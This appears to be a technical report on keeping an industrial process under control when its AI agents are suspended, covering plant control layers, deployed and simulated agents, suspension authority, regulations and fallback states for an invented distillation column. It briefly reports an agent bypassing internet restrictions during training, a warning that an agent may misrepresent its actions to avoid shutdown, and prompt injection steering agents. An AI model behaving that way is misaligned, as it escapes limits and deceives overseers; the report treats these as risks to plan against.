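# Running an industrial process when its AI agents are suspended: fallback control and operator notification

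## How AI agents take part in process control

Process control keeps a running plant at the conditions its owners want. The plant may be a refinery unit, a chemical reactor or the cooling system of a large building. Instruments measure temperatures, pressures, flows and levels, and controllers adjust valves, pumps and heaters in response. Conventional automation has done most of this work for decades, but in the last ten years or so companies have begun to hand parts of it to AI agents. An agent here is AI software that chooses and carries out actions on a process. It may use reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which actions bring the most reward, or a large language model, or both.

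A suspension is the removal of an agent from its role in control, by anyone and for any reason, while the process still needs controlling. An operator may distrust the agent, a connection may fail, or someone may order it off. Suspension is difficult because the process continues without the agent. A distillation column keeps boiling when its software stops, and liquid keeps flowing into its vessels. The control needed at that moment depends on what the agent was doing and which lower-level controllers were already running.

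### The layers of plant control

The bottom layer of a control system consists of sensors, which turn a level or a temperature into a signal, and actuators, mostly valves, which turn a signal into a change of flow.

Regulatory control sits directly above them. It consists of loops, and each loop takes one measurement, compares it with a setpoint and moves a valve to close the gap. The setpoint is the target value that the controller tries to hold. Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022), in *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of a chiller, which has a setpoint for the temperature of its chilled water. PID controllers dominate this layer, as *Survey and Tutorial of Reinforcement Learning Methods in Process Systems Engineering* (2025) notes. The letters stand for proportional, integral and derivative. If e is the error, the difference between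 setpoint and measurement, the controller computes

output = K × [ e + (1/Ti) × ∫ e dt + Td × de/dt ]

The proportional term responds to the current error, the integral term keeps adding correction as long as error remains, and the derivative term responds to how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose K, Ti and Td when they tune the loop. The calculation typically repeats every second or faster and uses only the loop's own measurement and setpoint, which is a large part of why it makes a good fallback.

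Control loops can also form a cascade, in which one controller's output is the setpoint of another. For example, a level controller may set the target flow, and a flow controller then moves the valve to reach it.

The regulatory loops run inside the distributed control system (DCS), the plant's main control system, which also runs the operators' displays. Supervisory control sits above the loops and changes their setpoints, while the loops adjust the valves. It is usually model predictive control, software that uses a model of the process to forecast its response and calculate the best moves several steps ahead. Suppliers often sell this layer as "advanced process control". Some plants also run real-time optimisation above it to find the most profitable targets.

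Alhazmi (2026), in *Large reasoning models for abnormal situation management in safety-critical industrial processes*, points out that all these layers are built for a plant operating within its design envelope. When a fault or an unusual disturbance takes the plant outside it, the only automatic responses are alarms and, as a last resort, a shutdown. An alarm signals an abnormal condition that requires a timely response from the operator. Operators handle the rest by watching the displays, changing setpoints, and, when a loop performs poorly, switching it to manual and setting the valve themselves.

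A separate safety instrumented system brings equipment to a safe state when a measured limit is crossed, an action known as a trip. It does not regulate the process, and suspending an agent does not affect it. A plant could in principle rely on this system alone and let the process trip whenever the agent is unavailable, but each shutdown would lose production and require stopping and restarting the plant, which is when process-safety incidents concentrate, as Alhazmi notes.

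### Four roles for an agent

An agent can act at several points in this structure. A table in Yokogawa (2022), an announcement by the Japanese automation company, distinguishes AI that proposes target values to people, AI that enters them into existing loops, and AI that sets the valves itself. An agent can also filter information.

An advisory agent forecasts or recommends, and a person acts. At TotalEnergies' Port Arthur refinery in Texas, Honeywell's Experion Operations Assistant monitors a delayed coking unit, which cracks heavy oil into lighter products and solid coke. BIC Magazine's *TotalEnergies pilots control room AI* reports that it forecast five potential events, on average 12 minutes before the alarm. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) gives an average of 5 to 10 minutes for pilots at Chevron and TotalEnergies. If the agent is suspended,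 operators lose this early warning, but the suspension itself doesn't move any valves or change any setpoints.

An agent that writes setpoints does the job of the supervisory layer, or of the upper controller in a cascade. When it is suspended, the loops below it keep working and hold the last setpoint they received, but the agent no longer adjusts it. The effect depends on what the adjustments were for. If they were saving a few per cent on energy, the plant keeps running at slightly higher cost. If they were correcting another variable, such as a level, the feedback loop for that variable is lost, even though every controller still on the display appears to be working normally.

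An agent can move an actuator, such as a valve, directly, with no control loop between them. If the agent is suspended, feedback control of the process variable stops immediately, and the valve either stays where it was or moves to a position that engineers have configured in the distributed control system (DCS). A PID loop can take over only if someone has already built and tuned one for that valve.

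An AI agent can filter information by grouping, ranking or hiding alarms before they reach the operator. *Honeywell and Chevron collaborate on AI-assisted solutions for refining processes*, published by Digital Refining, describes a related application that gives operators specific guidance on how to respond to alarms. Suspending a filtering agent leaves the process itself unchanged but changes the operator's job. The alarms it was holding back may all arrive at once, possibly as an alarm flood, in which alarms come faster than an operator can deal with them. It is perhaps worse if the agent stops but its suppression stays in force, because the alarm list then looks normal even if something is wrong.

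### Agents in operating plants

The best documented case in the chemical industry is a distillation column in Yokkaichi, Japan, formerly owned by JSR and now by ENEOS Materials. The column separates butadiene, a raw material for synthetic rubber, from substances that boil at nearly the same temperature. Keeping its liquid level steady without wasting steam requires adjusting two valves together as the weather changes the heat balance. The plant had tried and failed to automate this with its distributed control system (DCS) and with advanced process control, so operators worked both valves by hand.

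Yokogawa's agent now moves those valves. It uses a reinforcement-learning algorithm called Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming, which the company developed with the Nara Institute of Science and Technology. The agent learned on a simulator of the plant, and engineers then checked its choices against past and live data. For a period, operators typed its proposed valve positions into the DCS themselves before the agent took direct control. Yokogawa reports that it then ran the column for 35 consecutive days, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, with people only monitoring. The test resumed after a maintenance shutdown, and Yokogawa (2023) announced the agent's formal adoption after almost a year of control, reporting 40% less steam use than under manual operation.

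In Yokogawa's *"A world's first" is now routine*, an undated customer story that describes the agent as still in daily use, plant staff say they can "simply stop the AI and go back to normal DCS operation". For these two valves, that seems to mean manual control, because the DCS had never managed to run them automatically. An operator at the console adjusted both valves and intervened often when disturbances arrived. In the same interview, the staff remark that a human cannot operate the two valves at the same time. The plant has long experience of this fallback, but it takes up much of an operator's attention and presumably loses some of the steam saving.

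According to the interview, operators telephoned one of the staff several times during the 35 days to ask whether they might stop the agent, although nothing had failed, because it was making valve moves they had not thought of. Yokogawa lists the existing interlocks (logic that blocks an action unless certain conditions hold) and planned responses to AI malfunctions among its safety measures, but an operator who is uneasy about a working agent is not dealing with a malfunction.

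Google's data centres also moved from AI advice to AI control. In 2016 Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings to operators. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) reports that operators found the recommendations laborious to carry out, and that by 2018 the software was controlling the cooling itself. Every five minutes it reads thousands of sensors, predicts how different combinations of actions would affect energy use, and sends the actions it selects to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own limits before applying them. After some months of operation, the reported energy saving averaged around 30%.

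Gamble and Gao describe in unusual detail how the data centre's AI cooling control is switched off. Operators can leave AI control at any time, and the cooling then returns to the on-site rules and heuristics. If the AI violates a safety constraint, the system automatically switches to a "neutral state", smoothly, to prevent sudden changes. Unlike the butadiene column, the data centre has an automatic controller to go back to.

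Sources differ somewhat on whether this software counts as reinforcement learning. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) does not count it without a public primary source that establishes the point, while Luo and colleagues, many of them at DeepMind and Google, call their own reinforcement-learning algorithm similar to it. The classification hardly matters for a suspension, since the same rules take over either way.

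The later work by Luo and colleagues gives the strongest evidence that such a return can be routine. With Trane Technologies, a supplier of building-management systems, they put an agent in charge of the chiller plants at a university campus and a mixed-use commercial building for three months each. Every five minutes the agent chose 12 values, consisting of setpoints and on/off commands. The engineers had modified the building-management system to switch safely between the agent and its own rule-based program, the Sequence of Operations. They alternated the two daily for a fair comparison, so the program took over from the agent dozens of times at each site. The agent saved about 9% and 13% of energy at the two sites.

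The analysts excluded the two hours of data after each handover so that the effects of one controller would not count towards the other's result. Two hours was a cautious margin, not a measurement of how long the plant took to settle. Still, an agent's last decisions continue to affect a process for a while after the agent stops controlling it.

An agent of this kind can also give up control when nothing is broken. According to the *Survey*, the Trane agent hands control back to the Sequence of Operations when no available action is safe. Luo and colleagues had 59 constraints on actions and 24 on measurements, and found that the action constraints sometimes combined to leave no permitted action. *The Challenges of Using Reinforcement Learning for Controlling Industrial Energy Systems* (2026) describes brief suspensions on an industrial energy system, in which a fallback intervenes when a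 temperature leaves its allowed range and the agent resumes once the temperature returns to that range.

The newer industrial cases are larger and less informative. At Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia, several coordinated agents directly control acid gas removal, the step that uses an amine solvent to strip hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas. Yokogawa (2025) reports initial results of 10% to 15% less amine and steam use and about 5% less power use, with detailed evaluation still under way. Yokogawa connected the agents to its own distributed control system (DCS) to use the plant's existing safety functions. The announcement omits how long the agents have run and what controls the unit when they are off.

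At Borouge's petrochemical complex in Ruwais, in the United Arab Emirates, Honeywell (2026) demonstrated Experion Cognition, a platform whose agents act on the operator's behalf when something abnormal develops. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Borouge advances AI operations at Ruwais facility* reports that the trial took place in a live production environment and describes the gains as potential. Honeywell expects the product to help less experienced operators run plants with the knowledge of veterans. If it does, suspending the agents would be riskier, because operators who had relied on them would have to take over in the middle of the abnormal situation the agents had been handling.

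Nearly all of this information comes from the companies that built, sold or bought the agents, so their figures for savings deserve some caution. Where the companies don't mention fallbacks, their engineers may still have prepared them, since press releases may leave out such details.

### Language-model agents in simulated plants

Agents built on language models are at an earlier stage. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *From AI-assisted to AI-native Industrial Control*, describe AI in industrial control generally as an auxiliary added to conventional systems. Language models already advise operators through Honeywell's Operations Assistant, which uses them to analyse site data. The studies below let a language model change setpoints, but only in simulators.

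Alhazmi, who works at the chemical company SABIC, placed a language model above the regulatory loops of the Tennessee Eastman process, a standard simulation of a whole chemical plant that becomes unstable without control. The model could only change setpoints within limits, activate protective control schemes that engineers had prepared, run approved procedures, do nothing, or begin an orderly shutdown. It had no access to valves. A separate program checked every proposal against fixed limits. It also checked changes to setpoints or configuration against a six-hour forward simulation.

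The test had 13 scenarios, each run with three different patterns of measurement noise, for a total of 39 episodes. Five scenarios needed no intervention, five caused the plant to trip under basic regulatory control, and three required a change of product grade that the basic loops could not follow. The main model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet-5 at high reasoning effort, kept the plant within its hard limits in all 39 episodes. The plant tripped in 15 episodes under basic regulatory control. Two cheaper models kept it within its hard limits in 39 and 37 episodes, and Sonnet-5 at low effort did so in 38.

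Two controllers without a language model also scored 39 of 39, which makes those results less dramatic. One was a conventional controller that experts had designed for this plant. The other, the simplest alternative tested, was a scripted table of rules that reacted to alarm thresholds, using the same information and the same checks as the language model. The language model was far better at naming the fault, which it did at some point in the run in all 15 safety-critical episodes, against 2 of 15 for the table, but a plant can evidently stay within limits without a correct diagnosis. Alhazmi had also set the severity of the disturbances in advance so that the basic loops would trip every time, so 15 of 39 should not be read as an estimate of how often a real plant would need help.

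The baseline runs are the most relevant to planning a suspension because they show how this plant runs without an agent. The regulatory loops kept the plant within its limits in 24 episodes. In the other 15, the plant tripped, which a table of rules would have prevented. The study did not test removing an agent halfway through a disturbance, which is a harder test than having no agent from the start.

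*Safety-Gated Agentic Supervisory Control on a Coupled Distillation Benchmark* (Rosenthal, 2026) compared a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, with model predictive control on a simulated 40-stage distillation column. The language model wrote two composition setpoints every five minutes, and performance was measured by adding up the size of the error over time. When the column was moved to new targets away from its usual operating point, the language model's error was at most about 36% of the predictive controller's, but it was roughly ten times as large when rejecting disturbances. This is a sole-author preprint on one simulated column, though a second language model also did badly on disturbances. If the pattern holds, the fallback might control better than the agent during steady running, which fills most of a plant's year.

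In Rosenthal's software, if a safety check blocks a proposal, the system reuses the last accepted target. If the connection to the model fails, the control loop ends, with no retry and no substitute model. Ending the loop is sensible in an experiment, where a silent substitute would spoil the data, but a plant still needs something to take over control. *From Detection to Action* (Vyas, Gill and colleagues, 2026) provides for this by passing control to a safety fallback if its agents find no acceptable plan within a set time. The design was tested on a simulated mixing unit and a simulated reactor.

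### The example column

An invented distillation column can carry these ideas through the practical steps of a suspension. All its figures are made up for illustration.

Vapour leaves the top of the column, condenses, and drains into a vertical vessel called the reflux drum. Some of the liquid goes back into the column as reflux, which improves the separation, and the rest leaves as distillate, the product. Each of the two outgoing streams has a flow controller in the DCS.

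| Invented quantity | Value |
|---|---|
| Cross-section of the drum | 6 m² |
| Normal level | 1.5 m |
| High-level alarm | 2.1 m |
| High-level trip | 2.4 m |
| Condensate entering | 48 m³/h |
| Reflux leaving | 28 m³/h |
| Distillate leaving | 20 m³/h |
| Interval between the agent's setpoints | 60 s |

The agent has replaced a PID level controller as the upper controller in a cascade. It writes the setpoint of the distillate-flow controller once a minute and never adjusts the valve directly. Rosenthal left the drum level of his simulated column to a simple proportional controller throughout, whereas here only the agent corrects the level.

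The level changes at a rate equal to the difference between the flows in and out, divided by the cross-section:

rate of rise = (condensate − reflux − distillate) / 6 m²

When 48 m³/h of condensate enters the drum and 28 plus 20 m³/h leaves, the level stays constant. The drum does not correct an imbalance, because a higher level does not push more liquid through a flow-controlled line. Suppose the agent stops with the distillate setpoint at 20 m³/h, and a little more steam to the column raises the condensate flow to 49 m³/h. The flow controller keeps the distillate at 20 m³/h and shows no error, but the level rises by about 17 cm an hour, reaching the alarm after 3.6 hours and the trip after 5.4.

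## Who can suspend an agent, and what the rules require

The agent on the invented column can stop for reasons unrelated to how well it controls the level, and the reason affects what the plant should do next. Engineers therefore need a list of possible suspensions before they design a fallback. They can make one by following a single command from start to finish and asking, at each point, who or what could stop it.

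Suppose the column's level measurement goes from the DCS through a network gateway to a server running the agent's software. The software sends a request to a language model on an outside company's computers. A checking program compares the answer with fixed limits, and the new distillate setpoint goes back through the gateway to the flow controller. The console operator can break this route by switching the flow controller so that it no longer accepts the agent's setpoints. The checking program can reject the answer, the security team can close the gateway, and the maintenance department can take the server down for an update. Outside the plant, the model's provider can withdraw the model and a regulator can forbid its use. The network or the server can also fail.

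For each kind of suspension, engineers should estimate how much notice they would get, how long it would last, and whether they could still trust what the agent did beforehand. With enough notice, the plant can arrange an orderly handover instead of an immediate cut-off. An operator can perhaps run the process by hand for an hour, but not for three weeks. If the agent's last setpoint may be wrong, the fallback shouldn't start from it.

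| Source of the suspension | Notice | Likely duration | Agent's earlier commands and data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Console operator | As much as the operator chooses | Minutes to a shift | Usually sound, unless they were the reason for the suspension |
| Automatic monitor | None | Seconds to hours | Suspect until someone knows what triggered the monitor |
| Network, server or login failure | None | Minutes to a day | Sound at first, but soon out of date |
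| Security team | None to minutes | Days to weeks | Untrusted, including the agent's own records |
| Model's provider | None to months | Days to permanent | Usually sound if the reason is legal or commercial; suspect if the provider found a fault |
| Regulator | None to months | Weeks to permanent | Depends on the reason for the order |
| Planned maintenance | Days to weeks | Hours to days | Sound |

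These entries are rough expectations for planning, and each plant should replace them with its own.

On the invented column, it makes a large difference whether the agent's last setpoint can be trusted. Suppose 48 m³/h of condensate is entering the drum and the operator switches off a healthy agent. Its last distillate setpoint, 20 m³/h, keeps the drum level steady, so the operator can safely leave it there for a while. Now suppose the security team suspends the agent because an intruder has been feeding it false level readings, and its last setpoint was 17 m³/h. Each hour, 3 m³ more enters the drum than leaves it, so the level rises by 50 cm an hour and reaches the high-level alarm after 1.2 hours and the trip after 1.8. The flow controller shows no error in either case.

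After a security suspension, the plant has to find out what else the agent changed. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, guidance from Australia's cyber security centre (ASD's ACSC) and five partner agencies, describes how an attacker with an agent's credentials can act under its identity and leave logs that look legitimate. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which the US cybersecurity agency CISA wrote with agencies from six other countries, recommends logging AI decisions under an identity distinct from those of people and other machines. Engineers can then list and check every value sent under the agent's identity, although they can't tell from the log whether the agent or an intruder sent it.

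Security measures can cause suspensions. ASD's ACSC recommends that an agent authenticate again before every privileged call. If setpoint changes count as privileged calls, the column's agent would have to do this once a minute. An outage of the identity server would then suspend the agent even if the agent, the model and the network were all working.

Several agents can also stop at once if they share a model, a server or a supplier. ExecutiveGov's *NIST Identifies AI Incident Response and Security Gaps* reports a concern, raised at a workshop of the US standards institute NIST, that isolating one computer may not contain an agent with access to several tools and services. A security team that shares this concern has reason to cut off more than one machine. Japan's AI safety institute, Japan AISI, warns that organisations that fail to grasp the scope of an incident may suspend systems too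 widely. If a plant has one agent on the column and another filtering alarms, its operators could lose level control and face an alarm flood at once. The list should include such combinations, since one operator may be unable to manage both fallbacks together, even if each works separately.

### When a provider withdraws a model

Anthropic launched the language model Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 and had to withdraw it three days later. The US government's order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time on 12 June, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). The order, an export-control directive, barred access by any foreign national, inside or outside the United States. Anthropic disabled Fable 5 and a related model, Mythos 5, for all customers, including Americans, because it could not reliably check every user's nationality in real time,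 according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 after US lifts export controls* (2026). Anthropic's other models kept working.

AM.ee's *USA käsib Anthropicul välismaalased parimatest AI mudelitest eemal hoida* (2026), an Estonian news report, describes what happened to software that was using Fable 5. Running sessions ended with an error, and requests from developers' programs failed. New sessions in Anthropic's own products used the user's default model or the older Claude Opus 4.8. A process agent built on Fable 5 would have had its requests fail, with no substitute unless its developers had arranged one. Anthropic advised developers to move to other models, which is reasonable for a writing assistant, but in a plant a different model amounts to a new controller that nobody has tested on that process.

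Fable 5 returned on 1 July, after 18 days by the count in Happy Mag's *Anthropic's most powerful AI is back after an 18-day shutdown*. Customers who reached it through Amazon, Google or Microsoft waited longer, and The Tech Portal reported that Mythos 5 was available only to a limited number of vetted US organisations. Fable 5 came back with an added filter that blocks prompts linked to the security problem behind the order and sends them to Opus 4.8. A request about a drum level should not trigger a filter for hacking, but a plant would need to check that before relying on the model again. Probably no plant had put Fable 5 in control of a process within three days of its launch, so the case shows how abruptly a model can become unavailable but not how a plant copes.

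In September 2026, after an agent in a training run got around a restriction on its internet access, OpenAI announced a halt to other training, evaluation and tool use by its most capable models. Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026) treated the announcement as a pause in training. If that reading is right, OpenAI's own staff lost the use of the models but its customers did not. Still, the mention of tool use suggests an easily overlooked kind of suspension, in which a provider blocks a model's tools but keeps it available for questions. A plant's language-model agent could then still give advice but could not write a setpoint, because that requires operating other software.

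Customers can also lose a model for purely commercial reasons. On 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), OpenAI announced that it intended to end access to its models for Cursor, which makes an AI code editor. It proposed 12 November as the date, which gave about eleven weeks' notice. Cursor's users stood to lose service, although they had no part in the takeover. A plant that buys its agent from an automation supplier may be in a similar position, because the supplier may depend on a model from a company with which the plant has no contract.

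If an agent's model runs on the plant's own computers, no outside company can stop it by switching off a remote server, and a broken internet connection need not affect it. The plant should still check for hidden dependencies, such as a licence that the software has to renew online. CISA notes that some industrial devices with built-in AI may need an internet connection, and recommends asking vendors whether their products can run on site or without continuous access to the vendor's cloud. The rest of the table still applies much as before. A regulator can still forbid the agent, and the plant has to repair the server when it fails.

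A contract can require a supplier to name the model inside its agent and to pass on any warning of withdrawal the same day, though no contract would have delayed the Fable 5 directive. According to ExecutiveGov, the NIST workshop identified a need for stronger contract terms on incident notification and vendors' responsibilities.

### What the official texts ask for

Four official texts are most directly relevant to suspending an industrial agent. The EU AI Act will become binding, but only for some systems. The other three are voluntary guidance from government agencies.

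The December 2025 guidance from CISA and its partners is the closest fit because it covers operational technology, the computers that control physical equipment. It recommends that companies provide failsafe mechanisms to return any AI-enabled process to conventional automation or manual control, and that they set thresholds for going back to non-AI systems, such as when the AI's performance drops too low. It also recommends updating existing safety and incident procedures to cover the new ways an AI system can fail and how to bypass or replace it. For the invented column, that would mean adding a case such as "agent stops while its setpoint leaves the drum out of balance" to the plant's hazard study.

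The guidance sets no deadline for bringing the process back under control and doesn't explain how to choose between automation and manual operation. A company could therefore satisfy the wording by planning for an operator to move the valves by hand, even if a person couldn't do it fast enough. CISA does note that staff who rely heavily on AI may lose the manual skills they need when it fails, so there is reason to doubt such a plan if nobody has practised it.

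The agentic AI guidance from ASD's ACSC, whose release CISA (2026) announced on 1 May, covers agents built on language models in ordinary IT systems. It advises organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, which on a plain reading excludes control of a distillation column. For industrial systems, it refers readers to the December 2025 guidance. Its advice that an agent stop and escalate to a human reviewer when a situation is uncertain also needs care in a plant. Stopping is riskier for an agent controlling the column than for one sending email, because the drum can fill while the reviewer assesses the situation.

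The third voluntary text, *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (NIST, NSA and CISA, October 2026), has the most detail on shutdown. "Super intelligence" here means artificial intelligence. ExecutiveGov's *NSA Outlines Zero Trust Model for Operational Technology* explains that a presidential order of 29 September tells US agencies to use the new term. The practices deal with agents that take significant actions nobody instructed them to take, such as manipulating physical actuators without authorisation.

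NIST, NSA and CISA ask organisations to decide in advance how they will respond to defined scenarios, to automate those responses, and to build ways to block, contain or terminate an agent quickly. A law-firm summary in the National Law Review adds that organisations should automatically shut down the affected activity, pause similar agents and revoke any credentials the agent accessed. The Vanguard USA reports that shutdown policies should also cover failures of the software that monitors the agent. If a plant adopts this rule, a monitor crash will sometimes suspend an agent that is controlling the process well, so the plant should include that case in its defined scenarios.

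The agencies wrote these practices mainly for organisations that train and evaluate agents, though they "may also apply to deployers". A laboratory can usually terminate a test and leave nothing running, but a plant that copies the shutdown steps has to add a step that starts the fallback at the same moment.

The definition of an incident is another difficulty. If an attacker hides instructions in an agent's input and the agent obeys, NIST, NSA and CISA count the agent's actions as instructed, so those actions fall outside the main subject of the practices. TechRadar's *NIST published the script for rogue AI agents. What about the victims?*, an opinion piece by an executive of the security company Mitiga, calls this a blind spot. The executive has a product to sell, but the point holds for a plant, since the drum needs another controller whoever caused the bad setpoint. More suitable guidance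 may follow, as MeriTalk's *NIST Outlines AI Incident-Response Road Map* reports that NIST plans to update its main incident-response guide for AI and is considering a part on malfunctions and other unintended actions.

The EU AI Act sets legal duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk. Article 14 requires a design that lets the people overseeing a system override its output and interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that halts it in a safe state. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, and mentions backup or fail-safe plans as one way to make a system robust. Article 14 is about halting the AI system, so a plant has to define a safe state for the process separately.

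These duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July 2026. It moved the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for the uses listed in the Act's Annex III, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that EU product-safety law already covers (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026).

Many process agents may fall outside Articles 14 and 15. Annex III includes safety components in the supply of water, gas, heating and electricity, but does not list chemical production. The invented column's agent regulates a level, while a separate trip protects the drum, so it probably falls outside Annex III. An agent that acts as a safety component of a regulated product, such as pressure equipment, could still come under the two articles by the other route. A company with a borderline case needs legal advice, but it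 would want a stop button and a backup plan even if the Act did not apply.

### Who should have the authority

The voluntary texts do not settle who inside a plant may suspend an agent. CISA and its partners recommend that vendors give "the operator" control over disabling AI features. Their guidance often uses that word for the company that runs the infrastructure, as in "owners and operators", so a company could follow the advice and still let only head office disable them. Article 26 of the EU AI Act comes closer to an answer for high-risk systems by requiring the company using the system to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

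The console operator should be able to suspend the agent at any time without asking anyone. An operator is on duty day and night, sees the whole process, and knows things the agent has no data about, such as a colleague's radio report of a noisy pump. A distant team would have to answer the telephone, understand the situation and reach a decision within the time to limit, which is how long the process takes to reach a given limit if nobody corrects it. With the bad setpoint of 17 m³/h, the high-level alarm is 72 minutes away, and spending half an hour finding the right engineer would use more than 40% of that time. Many processes reach their limits faster than this one.

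Suspending an agent too late can also do more harm than suspending it needlessly. If the fallback is sound, a needless suspension wastes some energy or lowers product quality until the agent returns, but a late one can lead to a trip.

The US Occupational Safety and Health Administration's process-safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, requires plants that hold large quantities of hazardous chemicals to have written procedures that assign responsibility for emergency shutdown to qualified operators. The rule doesn't mention AI agents, but if operators can shut down the whole process, it makes little sense for them to need permission to switch off one of its controllers.

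A reasonable objection to letting operators suspend an agent without permission is that they may switch off a good one because it behaves in unfamiliar ways. If the operators at Yokkaichi had stopped the butadiene column's agent instead of telephoning first, the plant might have lost some of the steam saving for no benefit. Suspension can also do harm during a disturbance. If the basic loops cannot cope alone, as in some of Alhazmi's simulated episodes, switching off the agent could cause the trip the operator feared. Both problems call for training and a display that shows the operator what will take over. Requiring permission would do little about either, because the person giving it usually knows less about the state of the plant than the operator does.

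The telephone calls also suggest that formal authority to suspend an agent may not be enough if operators still feel they should ask first. Managers can help operators use that authority by writing it into the operating procedure and by reviewing suspensions afterwards without blaming the person who made them.

An automatic monitor should also act without waiting for approval, within thresholds the plant's engineers have set in advance. The agent should have no part in the decision to suspend it. ASD's ACSC warns that an AI agent may misrepresent its actions to avoid being shut down, and recommends that designers or operators, not the agent, decide when an action needs human approval.

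The security team also needs the power to suspend an agent. It should use a method that starts the fallback, and it should warn the console operators first unless the delay would be dangerous. If the team just cuts the connection, the operators may not learn that they have lost a controller until the level alarm sounds.

Returning an agent to service can require more approval than suspending it, because the fallback is already running and there is less hurry. The Vanguard USA reports that the October practices call for starting or resuming agents only if senior leadership is satisfied with the risk. A plant might give that decision to the unit's manager together with its control and security engineers, who would also confirm that the cause of the suspension is gone.

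## Choosing the state the process falls back to

The fallback state is how the control system runs a function after the agent that was running it is suspended. Engineers have to choose this state in advance for each function, because the control system may have to apply it within seconds.

The fallback options, from least to most disruptive, are to hold the agent's last command, move to a preset setpoint, return to a conventional controller, hand control to an operator, park the process at a low load, shut it down in sequence, or trip it. The milder options lose less production, but some leave a disturbance uncorrected, so the choice depends heavily on how soon the process would reach a limit.

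### How long the process can wait

The time to limit is the remaining distance to a limit divided by the speed of approach:

time to limit = (limit − present value) / rate of change

Alhazmi's software calculates it this way for every hard limit, using the slope of the recent trend. If the slope points away from the limit or is smaller than its standard error, the software reports the variable as stable.

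Suppose that extra steam raises the invented column's condensate flow to 60 m³/h just as the agent stops. The reflux and distillate flows together remove 48 m³/h. The excess of 12 m³/h, over a cross-section of 6 m², raises the level by 2 m an hour. The level reaches the alarm, 0.6 m above normal, after 18 minutes and the trip, 0.9 m above normal, after 27 minutes. In the earlier example, where the excess was 1 m³/h, it took 5.4 hours to reach the trip. Engineers should choose the fallback for the largest disturbance they consider credible, since an agent can stop during one.

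A trend can badly overstate the time left. Six minutes into this surge the level has risen by 20 cm, but a straight line fitted to the last four hours of readings would rise by less than half a centimetre an hour and put the trip more than a week away. The flow balance gives the right answer immediately, provided the plant can measure or estimate the condensate flow. Alhazmi's forward simulation can also be wrong. It has no access to the true disturbance, and it sometimes forecast that an action was safe when that action later contributed to a trip.

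The time to limit also depends on how the process behaves when nobody corrects it. In a self-regulating process, a disturbance produces its own counter-effect and the variable settles at a new value. If water enters a steam heater slightly colder and the steam valve stays where it is, the outlet temperature drops a little and then stops dropping. For a lasting disturbance of size d, a simple self-regulating process follows

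change after time t = G × d × (1 − e^(−t/τ))

where G is the gain, the final change per unit of disturbance, and τ is the time constant, which describes how quickly the process settles. If G × d is smaller than the distance to the limit, the process never gets there.

The reflux drum is an integrating process. Nothing counteracts an imbalance between its inflow and outflow, so even a small one eventually fills or empties the drum if it lasts. Holding the last command therefore suits the heater much better than the drum.

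Some processes are worse than integrating ones because their deviations accelerate. In a reactor that releases heat, for example, a rise in temperature can speed up the reaction, which then releases more heat. Dividing the distance to the limit by the current rate of change then overestimates the time available.

### Keeping the process at its normal load

Holding the last command is the least disruptive choice. It is right if the process is self-regulating or nearly in balance, the command was sound, and another controller or a person will take over well before the process could reach a limit. Where possible, the plant should hold a setpoint rather than a valve position, so that the lower-level control loop continues to correct for changes in pressure.

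A held command can be wrong even if the agent was working correctly when it issued it, because the agent may have meant to change it soon afterward. Suppose the agent found the drum level 20 cm too high and raised the distillate setpoint to 23 m³/h for a few minutes to lower the level. If the agent stops before reducing the setpoint again and the DCS holds 23 m³/h, the level falls by 50 cm an hour and keeps falling past its normal value.

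Moving to a preset setpoint avoids that problem and also replaces a command that someone has tampered with. It works if one value is safe in all the conditions in which the agent might stop. On the column, 20 m³/h suits normal running, but in the surge it would lead to a trip after 27 minutes. A preset of 24 m³/h would delay that trip to about 40 minutes, but with the normal 48 m³/h of condensate it would empty the drum in two and a quarter hours. A preset can also go out of date as the plant changes its feed or production rate, so someone has to review it. The agent should have no access to the stored value, because a faulty agent could corrupt its own fallback.

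Returning to a conventional controller is usually the best choice if the plant has kept one. Such a controller can, in effect, make an integrating process self-regulating. Suppose the proportional term of the column's old PID level controller has a gain of 40 m³/h of distillate per metre of level error. In the surge, the distillate flow has to rise by 12 m³/h to restore the balance, which takes a level error of 0.3 m. The level settles at 1.8 m, below the alarm, and the integral term then brings it back towards 1.5 m.

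This fallback still needs a reliable level reading and enough valve capacity. The distillate line has to carry 32 m³/h during the surge. If its valve passes only 28 m³/h when fully open, the other 4 m³/h accumulates and the level keeps rising. Switching to the fallback can also disturb the process, which the design of the transfer has to address.

The conventional controller may also be less capable than the agent. The basic loops tripped in 15 of Alhazmi's 39 episodes. The expert-designed controller, which never tripped, also corrected the composition of the reactants and cut production as a limit came near. A plant that keeps only its basic loops as a fallback may lack the controls it needs in an upset.

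Vyas and Mercangöz (2026), in *OperAItor*, simulated a reactor and a distillation column with eight conventional loops and ran them through 20 fault scenarios. Without an agent, 18 scenarios ended in a plant stop. With a language-model agent and a check on its actions, the number fell to between five and eight for three of the four models tested. Every scenario contained a fault, and a real plant would also have operators, so 18 out of 20 is not an estimate of how often suspending an agent would stop a plant. The study does show that some faults call for starting a standby pump or cutting the feed, which a level loop can't do however well it is tuned. If the agent has been taking such actions, the fallback has to include them, either as automatic logic or as a named task for the operator.

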